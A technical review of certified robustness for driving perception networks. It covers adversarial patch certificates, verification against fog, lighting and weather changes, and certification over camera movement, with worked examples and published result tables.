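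Surrounding light also affects how well an attack works. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack with fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp. The rate at which it hid signs from one detector fell from 92% to 31% as the surrounding light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux. Wang and colleagues tested their stickers in much brighter light, at 25,000 lux or more. The researchers behind the fluorescent attack tested it on research networks using dashcam video, not on a car's own sign recognition.

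These experiments measured a detector's output or the sign shown on the car's display. They didn't measure whether the car braked or changed speed, so they don't show how often a patch changes how a car drives.

### Certificates with a limit on patch size

A patch certificate proves that a network's answer stays correct for every patch up to a stated size, whatever the patch shows and wherever it appears. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the methods and found three basic techniques.

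The earliest method used bound propagation and let the pixels inside the patch take any valid value. Training took a great deal of compute, and the method worked only on small images. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 52% against patches covering 0.4% of the image.

Many later methods classify small regions of the image separately and take a vote. Suppose a network classifies 224 vertical bands of a 224-pixel-wide image, one starting at each column and each 19 pixels wide. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 bands. Switching one band's vote from the right class to another reduces the lead by two, so the patch can't change the result if the right class leads every other class by more than 100 votes. But a narrow band often shows too little to recognise the object, so these methods classify only about 50% to 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with over 80% for ordinary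 networks.

Masking avoids most of this loss by covering part of the image and classifying the rest with an ordinary network, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) addresses this problem for classifiers with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide needs masks at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image, a 6 by 6 grid of masks with s = 33 requires masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

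To classify an image, the method does the following:

1. It runs the network on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask that gave a minority answer. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and runs the network again. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

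To certify a patch-free test image, the method applies every possible pair of masks. If the network labels the image correctly under every pair, no single patch up to the stated size can make the method return a wrong label.

The proof uses the fact that once a mask covers the patch, the image is identical to the original, unpatched image with the same mask. At least one first-round mask covers the patch and gives the right label, so the first-round predictions can't all be the same wrong label. A wrong minority prediction can't pass the second round either, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right label.

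If the majority answer is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is among those with a minority answer. Adding any second mask to it produces an image already checked during certification, so all 36 answers agree on the right label and the method returns that label before reaching step 3.

PatchCleanser with a vision transformer classified about 84% of ImageNet photographs correctly, less than one percentage point below the same transformer without the defence. The table shows PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on 224 by 224 images.

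| Patches allowed | Share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 1% | 66.4% |
| One square | 2% | 62.1% |
| One square | 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 × 64 | 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 × 112 | 25% | 20.5% |
| One rectangle of any proportions | 1% | 49.8% (500 images) |
| Two squares of 1% each | 2% | 45.8% (500 images) |

Classifying an image took 0.67 seconds on average. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but reduced certified accuracy for a 2% patch from 62% to 44%.

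Later work has extended the method. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the image, which reduces the computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) uses the two rounds of masks for classifiers that give one image several labels.

Other methods guarantee only a warning that a patch is present, which is easier to certify. One such method reached 74% on ImageNet against a 2% patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of guarantee to images that the network misclassifies or labels inconsistently under different masks. However, an attacker can trigger the warning on purpose, so a driverless car needs a safe response to it.

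### When the image already contains a patch

The certified accuracies above come from labelled images without patches, but an image from the road has no label and may already contain a patch. A masking method could check whether the model's prediction under every pair of masks matches its prediction on the unmasked image. If a patch has changed the unmasked prediction, covering the patch changes it back, so the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but without a certificate.

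*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this. Its method looks for a mask that, once applied, leaves the predicted label unchanged under any combination of three more masks. If it finds one, adding another patch to the image can't change the method's label. The original image differs from the attacked one only within a single patch, so it must get the same label. The certificate therefore shows that the attack hasn't changed the label, but not that the label is correct.

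The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35% of the images on which the attack fooled the undefended network. With 32 by 32 patches, this fell to 25%. PatchCURE certified none of these images at either patch size.

The stricter check lowers certified accuracy. On photographs without patches, MRCert's certified accuracy for a 32 by 32 patch was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. MRCert also took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

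### Finding objects despite a patch

PatchCleanser's masks are too large to use for detecting small objects in a full camera frame. With a 6 by 6 grid, a 100 by 100 pixel patch on the running example requires masks of 403 by 263 pixels, each large enough to cover a pedestrian 40 pixels tall.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses a different set of masks for detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the method runs the detector on each part with the other blacked out, which makes 120 runs. Whatever the patch's shape, any line that doesn't cross it leaves one part free of the patch. If that part contains enough of the object, an ordinary detector can find it.

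The method then combines the results:

1. It runs the detector on the whole image and keeps all the boxes it finds.
2. It discards a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the whole image covers more than 60% of its area.
3. It merges the remaining boxes that largely overlap and adds them to the output.

The certificate has to allow for an attacker who might plant a false box to make the method discard a good one. Suppose a masked image gives a box of 1,000 pixels, of which 900 lie on a pedestrian. A planted box has to cover more than 600 of those 1,000 pixels to displace it. At most 100 of the covered pixels lie off the pedestrian, so the planted box still covers more than 500 pixels of the pedestrian. To certify an object, the method checks that every possible patch position leaves at least one good box that passes this kind of test.

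Xiang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a set of driving images of about 1240 by 375 pixels. They used a square patch covering 1% of the image, or about 68 by 68 pixels. They set the detector to find 80% of the labelled cars, pedestrians and cyclists on images without a patch. The table shows the share of objects with a certificate for this method and for DetectorGuard, an earlier method that guarantees only a warning.

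| Where the patch may be | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 8.3% |
| Over the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

The 82.3% is higher than the detector's ordinary 80% because the certificate counts an object as found if a box covers any part of it, while the ordinary measure requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by at least half of their combined area. A certified box could even fill the whole frame, which would show that a pedestrian was present but not where.

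The last row applies to a sticker on a sign or a vehicle. Part of the problem is that a patch can completely cover a small object, and then no method can find it. On the running frame, a 1% patch measures 144 by 144 pixels.

The certificate also covers only attacks that hide objects. An attacker can still make the detector report an object that isn't there, and false signs were the more successful attack on production cars.

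With ten lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker took 0.77 seconds per image on one graphics card. Using eight cards and smaller images reduced this to 0.04 seconds, or 25 frames a second. Certified defenses for segmentation are less advanced. The 2023 survey lists one and rates both its robustness and its ordinary accuracy as low.

### What a patch certificate assumes

Most certificates assume only one patch. The PatchCleanser results show that splitting the same area into two squares makes certification much harder. Zhou and colleagues found that neither of the two methods they compared with MRCert could certify any 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

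The certificate also depends on a maximum patch size and a set of allowed shapes. ObjectSeeker can run without this information, but its certificate still applies only to a particular size and shape. If a patch is larger than expected, PatchCleanser may have no mask that covers it completely, and the proof no longer applies.

A mask-based certificate holds only if the patch changes nothing outside the area it covers, which is hard to ensure with a real camera. Demosaicing and JPEG compression spread the patch's effect to nearby pixels, so the masks need a margin around the patch. A bright patch can also make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole frame, and a mask that covers only the patch cannot undo this darkening.

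In other respects the certificates are stricter than necessary. They cover patches with any pixel values, including colours that a printer can't produce or that daylight would wash out.

### The same sticker at 40 metres and at 10 metres

A patch grows in the image as the car approaches. Its width in pixels is f · w / D, where w is its real width, D is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The following figures assume that the sticker is 20 centimetres square and that f is 2,000, which gives the running frame a horizontal field of view of about 51 degrees.

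| | At 40 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker in the frame | 10 × 10 pixels | 40 × 40 pixels |
| Share of the frame | 0.005% | 0.08% |
| L2 norm, if each value moves by half the range | 8.7 | 35 |

When the distance falls to a quarter, the sticker's area in the image becomes 16 times as large and its L2 norm four times as large. Even at 40 metres, the norm is more than ten times the certified radius of 0.82. A certificate for patches of up to 32 by 32 pixels in the frame covers the sticker at 40 metres but stops covering it at 12.5 metres. The designer therefore has to choose the maximum patch size for the shortest distance at which the system still needs to read the sign.

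Cropping the sign and resizing it to a fixed size stops the patch from growing, but the patch then takes up much more of the image. On a sign 75 centimetres wide, the sticker covers 7% of a square crop at any distance. In a 224 by 224 pixel crop, it is about 60 pixels wide, close to the size at which PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46%.

At 50 km/h, the car takes about 2.2 seconds to get from 40 metres to 10, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records 65 frames in that time. If the car remembers signs, reading the sign correctly for about one second is enough to defeat a sticker meant to hide it. Ruling out a false sign requires protection on all 65 frames, but PatchCleanser takes 0.67 seconds per image, so it could process only three of them in those 2.2 seconds.

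## Does a certified radius cover weather and changes of light?

Weather and changes of light fall far outside every radius certified on street scenes, because they alter most of a frame's pixel values at once, often by dozens of grey levels. The probability argument that works for camera noise doesn't help either, because fog shifts the image in one direction in pixel space, and the network may be sensitive to that direction.

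To model changes in weather and light, researchers have built perturbation sets from one or a few quantities, such as fog density. Verifiers can prove properties over these sets even when the changes are large enough for any driver to notice. The value of such a proof depends on whether the set contains the images a camera would record in that weather.

### How far weather moves an image

The simplest change of light brightens every value by the same amount. Brightening the running frame by one grey level has an L2 norm of 9.8, so the L2 radii certified on street scenes, which are at most 0.82, don't cover it. An L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels covers uniform brightening of up to 2 grey levels, but a person would hardly see that change.

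A shadow that darkens a tenth of the frame by 30 grey levels has an L2 norm of about 93, so a certified radius of 0.82 does not cover it. For weather that affects the whole frame, the same radius covers only changes that average at most 0.084 grey levels per colour value.

*Raindrop Clarity* (2024) contains pictures taken by a stationary camera, with and without raindrops in view, for testing programs that remove the drops. The best daytime score is 26.08 decibels, which corresponds to a remaining error of roughly 13 grey levels per value. On the running example frame, that error has an L2 norm of about 124, which counts only the difference left after the program has processed the picture.

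### A ball large enough for night

Enlarging the radius until the ball includes a night image doesn't work. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that a ball that large also contains images no camera can form. They conclude that we can learn nothing from a bound over that ball about the disturbances a vehicle meets.

If the ball around a daytime image is large enough to contain the same scene at night, a proof for the whole ball would cover night as well. But no useful network could have such a proof, just as none could for a ball large enough to cover a patch. If some values change by 150 grey levels between day and night, the ball also contains daytime images in which a lane marking is missing or bends the other way, and the network would have to steer almost identically on all of them.

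A failed proof tells an engineer little, because the counterexample may be a picture that no weather could produce.

### One number for the whole image

The alternative is to let the verifier vary the brightness instead of the pixels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, put an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness and contrast, with values from 0 to 1, the layer computes

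x′ = min(max((1 + c) · x + b, 0), 1)

Here x is a value in the original image, b is the change in brightness and c is the change in contrast. The image is now fixed, and only the inputs b and c vary. The layer can limit a number y to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1). For y = 1.3, this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1. Since the layer uses the same ReLU function as the rest of the network, an existing verifier can handle it without changes.

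The table gives results for a network that classifies German traffic signs. In the "pixel box" column, the verifier first converts the change into an independent range for each value, as an L-infinity certificate does. In the next two columns, it keeps the single parameter, and "split" means it also divides the parameter's range into short pieces. The last column shows the smallest change at which a search found a wrong answer.

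| Change | Scale | Pixel box | One parameter | One parameter, split | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0 to 6, a full colour circle | 0.015 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0 to 1 | 0.010 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0 (black) to 1 (white) | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For lightness, the certified range is about 130 times larger on the same network. A pixel box lets one value brighten while its neighbour darkens, and most of the difficulty in certifying it comes from these combinations. The figures are averages over 200 images. Mohapatra and colleagues checked each image against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than ruling out every wrong class.

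Splitting the parameter range matters most when the parameter moves the image along a curved path. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a verifier certifies a set of images in one pass with linear bounds, it also certifies every blend of those images. A blend of images far apart on the curve can belong to another class, in which case the proof must fail. Short pieces of the curve are nearly straight, so blends of the images within each piece stay close to the curve. If the path is straight, blending adds no images outside it, but splitting still tightens the bounds inside the network.

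### Haze and fog

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, used a straight path for haze. They mixed every pixel x with a single haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − h) · x + h · C

The haze level h runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a uniform sheet of colour. The verification covered two small networks on 32 by 32 pixel images of speed limit signs. In six published examples, the smallest harmful L-infinity change was between about 0.5 and 2.5 grey levels, and the smallest harmful haze level was between 0.225 and 0.830. Even at 0.225, white haze moves a mid-grey value by about 29 grey levels.

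The networks also ranked differently on the two measures. On two of the six signs, the network that withstood the larger L-infinity change withstood less haze. On a third sign, the networks had equal L-infinity limits, but one withstood twice as much haze. The L-infinity limits come in steps of about one grey level, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a larger certified radius evidently doesn't guarantee that a network withstands more haze.

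A network can also fail in light haze and recover in thicker haze. One network mislabeled an everyday photograph at h = 0.072, labeled it correctly at 0.18, and mislabeled it again at 0.365. Testing with a binary search, which starts at 0.5 and halves the interval at each step, had found only the last failure. The network was wrong at 0.5 and right at 0.25, so the search never tested values below 0.25. The verifier covered the whole range and found the earlier failure.

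Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a uniform haze leaves out. The usual formula, named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Fog changes a pixel's value from J in clear air to Jt + A(1 − t), where A is the brightness of the fog and t = e^(−βd) for fog of density β and an object at distance d. The visibility is about 3/β. For example, a dark symbol on a sign might have J = 50 in fog with A = 200 and a visibility of 100 metres. At 10 metres, t is 0.74 and the symbol appears at grey level 89. At 40 metres, t is 0.30 and it appears at 155. The fog has changed the nearer symbol by 39 grey levels and the farther one by 105, so the verifier needs the distance to every point in the image as well as β.

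### Steering in simulated fog, darkness and low sun

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues extended this approach from labels to steering. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because it can render the same view in different conditions. The virtual car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway and on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. A network controlled only the steering, using images from one front camera.

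Each road had two networks, one trained only on clear weather and the other on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. All four are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The software crops the 640 by 480 camera image to the road and shrinks it. The highway networks receive 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 values, which is about 0.1% of the values in this report's running example frame. The arterial networks needed a larger input to stay in lane.

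About every 14 metres along the road, Ghalan and colleagues took a clear image and one in the other condition from exactly the same camera position. They joined the two by a straight line:

x(s) = clear + s · (condition − clear), for s from 0 to 1

The parameter s sets the strength of the condition, but its effect differs across pixels. In the night images, for example, the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker. Low sun was the strongest disturbance on the arterial road, where hills put the whole road in shadow.

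The method then has four steps:

1. At each position, the verifier divides the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and uses bound propagation to limit the steering output on each.
2. It takes the worst of the 16 limits and subtracts the steering that the same network produces on the clear image.
3. It averages these deviations over all positions on the road.
4. It certifies the network for that condition if the average can't exceed 0.0120 of the 70-degree steering limit, or 0.84 degrees.

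The tolerance is based on the room in the lane, which is 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. A steering error of Δ radians, held for T seconds at speed v, moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by v²T²Δ/(2L). With T = 1.85 seconds and a speed of 20 miles per hour, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car the full 0.668 metres. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway laps and used the same value on the arterial road. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 60 miles per hour it would be a ninth as large for the same T.

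Each network also drove three laps in each condition. The table leaves out clear weather, for which the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training | Condition | Largest offset from lane centre | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not certified |
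| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Certified |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | Not certified |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | Not certified |
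| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Certified |

The verifier's result matched the driving result in 10 of the 12 cases, and no certified network left its lane, though in the last case the car used all the room it had.

In the two mismatches, the mixed network drove the arterial road cleanly in fog and at night but did not get a certificate. The certificate allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at every position, whereas a lap has one strength throughout. With one strength for the whole road, neither case exceeds the tolerance. When the strength at each position is chosen to push the steering the same way, the average deviation reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that do this, so a tighter verifier couldn't certify either case. Fog comes in banks, but it is very unlikely to vary every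 14 metres in the one pattern that always pushes the steering to the same side.

Testing ten strengths at each of the 133 positions takes only 1,330 runs of the network. This is enough to find the worst combination of those strengths, because the average deviation is largest when the deviation at each position is largest. Ghalan and colleagues note that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far more than anyone could drive, but this overstates the verifier's advantage over testing. The verifier adds a guarantee for the strengths between those ten.

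### Trouble at partial strength

Some of the networks did worse at an intermediate strength than at full strength. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the average deviation in fog was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. Under low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. This network would have passed in both conditions if only the full-strength images had been checked.

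Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car left the lane on every lap at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance. An image at s = 0.41 can't have caused this, because none occurred during the laps. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths. In fog, the excess at s = 0.41 is also so small that it disappears if T is 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85.

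More likely, the average over the whole road hides local errors. By the formula above, an error of four times the tolerance that lasts 1.85 seconds carries the car out of its lane. If it occurs at only one of the 133 positions, it adds 3% of the tolerance to the average. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues judged each network by its worst single frame, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few seconds of driving would fit the formula better than either measure.

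The verifier also works only with images from fixed positions along the route. If a car drifts sideways, its camera captures the road from a different position, and the certificate doesn't apply to those images.

### Does the line pass through real fog?

A linear blend of a clear and a foggy image only approximates thinner fog. In the fog example, the two signs are 10 and 40 metres away. If the clear image is blended equally with the one at 100 metres' visibility, then by the Koschmieder formula the nearer sign looks as it would at a visibility of about 215 metres and the farther one as it would at about 280, which no single fog density can produce. The difference is modest, but a failure at s = 0.41 still needs to be confirmed with fog rendered at that density.

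The line is also infinitely thin, so rounding a blended image to whole grey levels is enough to move it off the line. Strictly speaking, the certificate therefore covers almost no image that a camera could store. One remedy is to certify every image within a small radius of the line. The verifier then has to let all the input values vary again, but only slightly.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried the Koschmieder formula itself but abandoned it. On the road area of the image, the formula accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the pixel values of CARLA's fog (R² = 0.848), but the network's steering reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night also failed this steering comparison.

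An R² of 0.848 means that the formula's typical error is √0.152, or 39%, of the standard deviation of the pixel values. If the values on a foggy road have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, the formula is typically wrong by about 8. Over an input of 84 by 28 pixels, this error amounts to an L2 distance of about 2.6, several times the largest radius certified on street scenes. If the errors fall on the lane markings, they can affect the steering more than the fog does.

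This applies to any weather model, even one that matches the pixels closely. Validating a weather model for a particular network requires running that network on both modelled and real images and comparing the outputs. In the CARLA study, the mismatch would have made certificates harder to get. For another network, the formula's fog might be easier than real fog, so the network could be certified on the formula's fog and still fail in real fog.

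CARLA's fog is also a model, and the study compared the formula only with CARLA, so it doesn't show that rendered images resemble real fog on roads more closely than formulas do. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), which fits the fog formula to recordings from real roads, states that fully simulated data cannot replace real recordings where safety is at stake.

### Real photographs as endpoints

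Using photographs instead of renders would avoid part of this problem, but the two photographs in each pair must differ only in the weather. *SynFog* (2024) calls it almost impossible to obtain a clear image that matches a real foggy one pixel by pixel. Ghalan and colleagues considered ACDC, which pairs bad-weather photographs with clear views of the same places, but rejected it because the photographs come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic also differ.

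Better pairs exist for some conditions. *DarkDriving* (2026) contains 13,811 pairs of day and night images from a large test field. Software matched the camera positions, and four people then spent five hours each removing pairs whose moving objects differed or whose alignment was off by around a decimetre. Even a sideways error of one centimetre shifts an object 10 metres away by two pixels, at the focal length of 2,000 pixels used for the sticker example. The difference between the two photographs then includes displaced edges, and a blend of them shows each edge twice.

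Exactly matched images with and without fog can be recorded indoors. *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) describes a chamber with a fog machine, fixed objects and a small remote-controlled car. The camera recorded each position of the car without fog and then at decreasing densities as the fog cleared. Researchers could use such recordings to test whether a blend of a clear and a foggy image resembles thinner fog, though only on a miniature scene.

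### Weather from a generator

No simple formula describes how snow changes the image of a traffic sign, and matching images of the same sign with and without snow are rarely available. A generator, a neural network that produces images, can instead learn the change from examples. The verifier then treats the generator and the driving network as a single network whose only varying input is the strength of the weather.

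*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents a framework of this kind called GCERT. Its weather generator learns from two collections of photographs, such as one from sunny days and one from rainy days, which don't have to show the same places. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the generator applies the rain or fog. The table shows the share of 500 dashcam images for which the verifier proved that a network's steering decision stays the same.

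| Weather weight | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

These images are 256 by 128 pixels, or 98,304 values. That is about 14 times as many values as the highway networks in CARLA take as input, and 1.6% as many as the running frame has. The verifier is incomplete, so the true shares may be higher.

The weights are hard to relate to road conditions because a weight of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a measured rainfall or visibility. Yuan and colleagues also train the generator to keep intermediate images close to the shortest path between the unchanged image and the fully changed one. This makes the strength increase smoothly, but it also pulls half-strength rain towards a simple blend of the two images, which has the same drawback as the line between two renders. The certificate covers only the kinds of change in the generator's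 training data.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a different type of generator, which describes each change with a short list of numbers. Their perturbation set contains every image the generator can produce while that list is within a distance δ of its typical value. They tested 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For learned fog, the verifier certified 84 of them at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. For learned changes of brightness, it certified 97, 96 and 86 at the same distances.

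The generator scales δ separately for each image, so the same δ can produce different amounts of fog in two photographs. The generator also learned from artificial fog, which a program had added to the training images.

Scaling the method up would be difficult. The generator's last layer has one S-shaped function for each of the 3,072 output values, and the verifier has to enclose each curve between straight lines. The running frame would require 6.2 million of these functions. Even on the small photographs, the average time per image for fog rose from 34 seconds at δ = 0.1 to 256 seconds at δ = 0.5.

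Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. When a proof fails, an engineer can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced an unrealistic picture. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, so someone has to check the generator separately.

### Droplets, glare and moving rain

Some effects of weather arise at the camera rather than in the scene. For the foggy-driving study *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), researchers first mounted a camera outside the windscreen, but dew formed on the lens very shortly after the car began to move, causing severe blur and loss of contrast. Moving the camera behind the windscreen prevented this. A render that includes only the fog between the camera and the road omits the dew, so a certificate based on it applies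 only to a dry lens.

Raindrops on the glass are more like patches than like fog. *Raindrop Clarity* shows that its paired images differ only where the drops are. The camera may focus on either the drops or the road, blurring the other. A masking certificate could cover one drop of limited size, but a wet windscreen has many drops.

Blending a clear image with one taken in full glare doesn't reproduce partial glare, because a camera can't record values above its maximum. Suppose part of the road has grey level 100 and low sun adds 400 levels of stray light. The camera stores its maximum, 255. With half as much stray light the total is 300, so the camera still stores 255 and the road remains invisible. An equal blend of the clear and full-glare images gives about 178 and keeps half of the road's contrast, so it makes partial glare look much milder than it is. The low-sun images in the CARLA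 study don't test this, because the road lay in shadow. Blends also get the camera's noise wrong, because *SynFog* notes that noise in real fog varies with the fog's density.

Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because CARLA's rain has a random element that changes over time. Images on a line between a clear image and one rainy image have the same streaks as the rainy image at lower contrast, with none in new places. But in heavy rain, a car's camera running at 30 frames a second records a new pattern of streaks in every frame. Allowing blends of many rainy images would widen the set, though streaks would still appear only where one of those images has them. Testing on randomly generated rain can estimate how often the network fails, as random testing can for camera noise, but it gives no guarantee for the worst pattern.

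## Does a certified radius cover movement of the camera?

Certified radii don't cover camera movements, even ones too small for a driver to notice. When a camera turns by a tenth of a degree, the picture shifts by several pixels, and pixel values next to a sharp edge change by the full contrast between its two sides. As with fog, the probability argument for camera noise doesn't help here.

Researchers have instead defined perturbation sets by the camera's movement, in degrees or metres. In a simulated room, smoothing methods have certified robustness to camera movements of several centimetres and several degrees. The one method with a deterministic guarantee for changes of perspective has certified no traffic signs.

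### A tenth of a degree

If a camera turns sideways by an angle θ, the centre of its picture shifts by f · tan θ, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels from the sticker example, a turn of 0.1 degrees shifts the centre by 3.5 pixels and the left and right margins by about 4.3. A camera on a bracket 10 centimetres wide turns that far if one end of the bracket moves by only 0.17 millimetres.

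A plain square sign 75 centimetres wide and 20 metres away measures 75 by 75 pixels in the frame. If it is 100 grey levels brighter than its background in all three colours, a sideways shift of one pixel changes a column of 75 pixels at each side of the sign, or 450 values, by 100 grey levels each. The L2 norm of this change is 8.3, ten times the largest radius certified on street scenes. Turning the camera by 0.1 degrees gives a norm of about 15.

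Smaller shifts change the edge values by less, because a pixel that straddles an edge records a mixture of the two sides. An L2 radius of 0.82 covers a shift of about a tenth of a pixel, or 0.003 degrees, and an L-infinity radius of 2 grey levels covers 0.0006 degrees. The L2 figure includes only the edges of one traffic sign. A street has many more edges, so the L2 radius covers an even smaller angle there.

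### From an angle to a range of pixel values

Only six numbers are needed to describe the camera's position and orientation, together called its *pose*. If the scene stays the same, these numbers determine the image, so a verifier can let the pose vary, as it did with brightness and fog. But a pixel's value doesn't change linearly as the camera turns. It may stay dark, jump to white as the border of a sign passes over it, and then settle at grey.

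Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, handle this for flat objects such as signs and road markings. Two views of a flat surface are related by a *homography*, a formula that gives each point's place in one view from its place in the other:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the distance to the surface. The effect of a change of position depends on t/d, so verification requires knowing d. When the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not.

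For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, the formula for the horizontal position simplifies. A pixel that looks out at an angle α from the camera's axis now shows what was previously at

u₀ = x_c + f · tan(α + ψ)

where x_c is the centre of the image. The method then has four steps:

1. For each pixel in the turned view, it finds the corresponding place in the original image and interpolates between the four nearest pixels. This gives the pixel's value as a function of the angle.
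2. It splits the range of angles into pieces, samples the function on each piece, and fits straight lines below and above the samples.
3. The function may cross a line between two samples, so the method calculates how far it could cross and moves the line by that amount.
4. It passes the lines to a verifier called VENUS, which tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for all images between them.

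The third step uses a Lipschitz constant, here a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the function can change with the angle. Suppose a lower line is too high by 1 grey level at one end of a 0.1-degree interval and by 2 at the other, and the gap can change by at most 30 grey levels per degree. Between the ends, the line can then be too high by at most (1 + 2)/2 + 30 × 0.1/2 = 3 grey levels, so lowering it by 3 ensures that it is not above the function anywhere in the interval. If this bound of 3 is too loose, the method splits the interval and samples again.

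The proof depends on this constant being large enough, because otherwise the lines may not enclose every image. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code, which had left out a term.

In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) use the same kind of geometry to estimate the pose itself. They take a target of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings, and calculate where its corners could appear for a box of possible poses. This gives an outline that contains the target in every image from that box. Given a real image, the method discards each box whose outline doesn't fit and narrows down the rest. The remaining boxes are guaranteed to contain the true pose if the target's shape is known and the image noise stays within a stated limit. The method uses black and white images from a camera that detects changes in brightness, so the guarantee doesn't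 apply to a network that takes colour frames as input.

### No certified signs

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification contest on 100 images per dataset, with one kind of movement at a time. The table shows the percentage of images certified. Each rotation ranges from 0 to 5 degrees and each change of position from 0 to 1 metre.

| Movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
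|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the viewing direction) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up and down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left and right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

For digits, the certified share fell as the range of yaw angles widened, from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

The sign network is the contest's 30 by 30 pixel binarized network. The main results list 178 timeouts for it, which would leave about 30% of the checks undecided, given 100 images and six movements. A more detailed table in the same paper shows timeouts for other networks but none for this one, so the true number is unclear.

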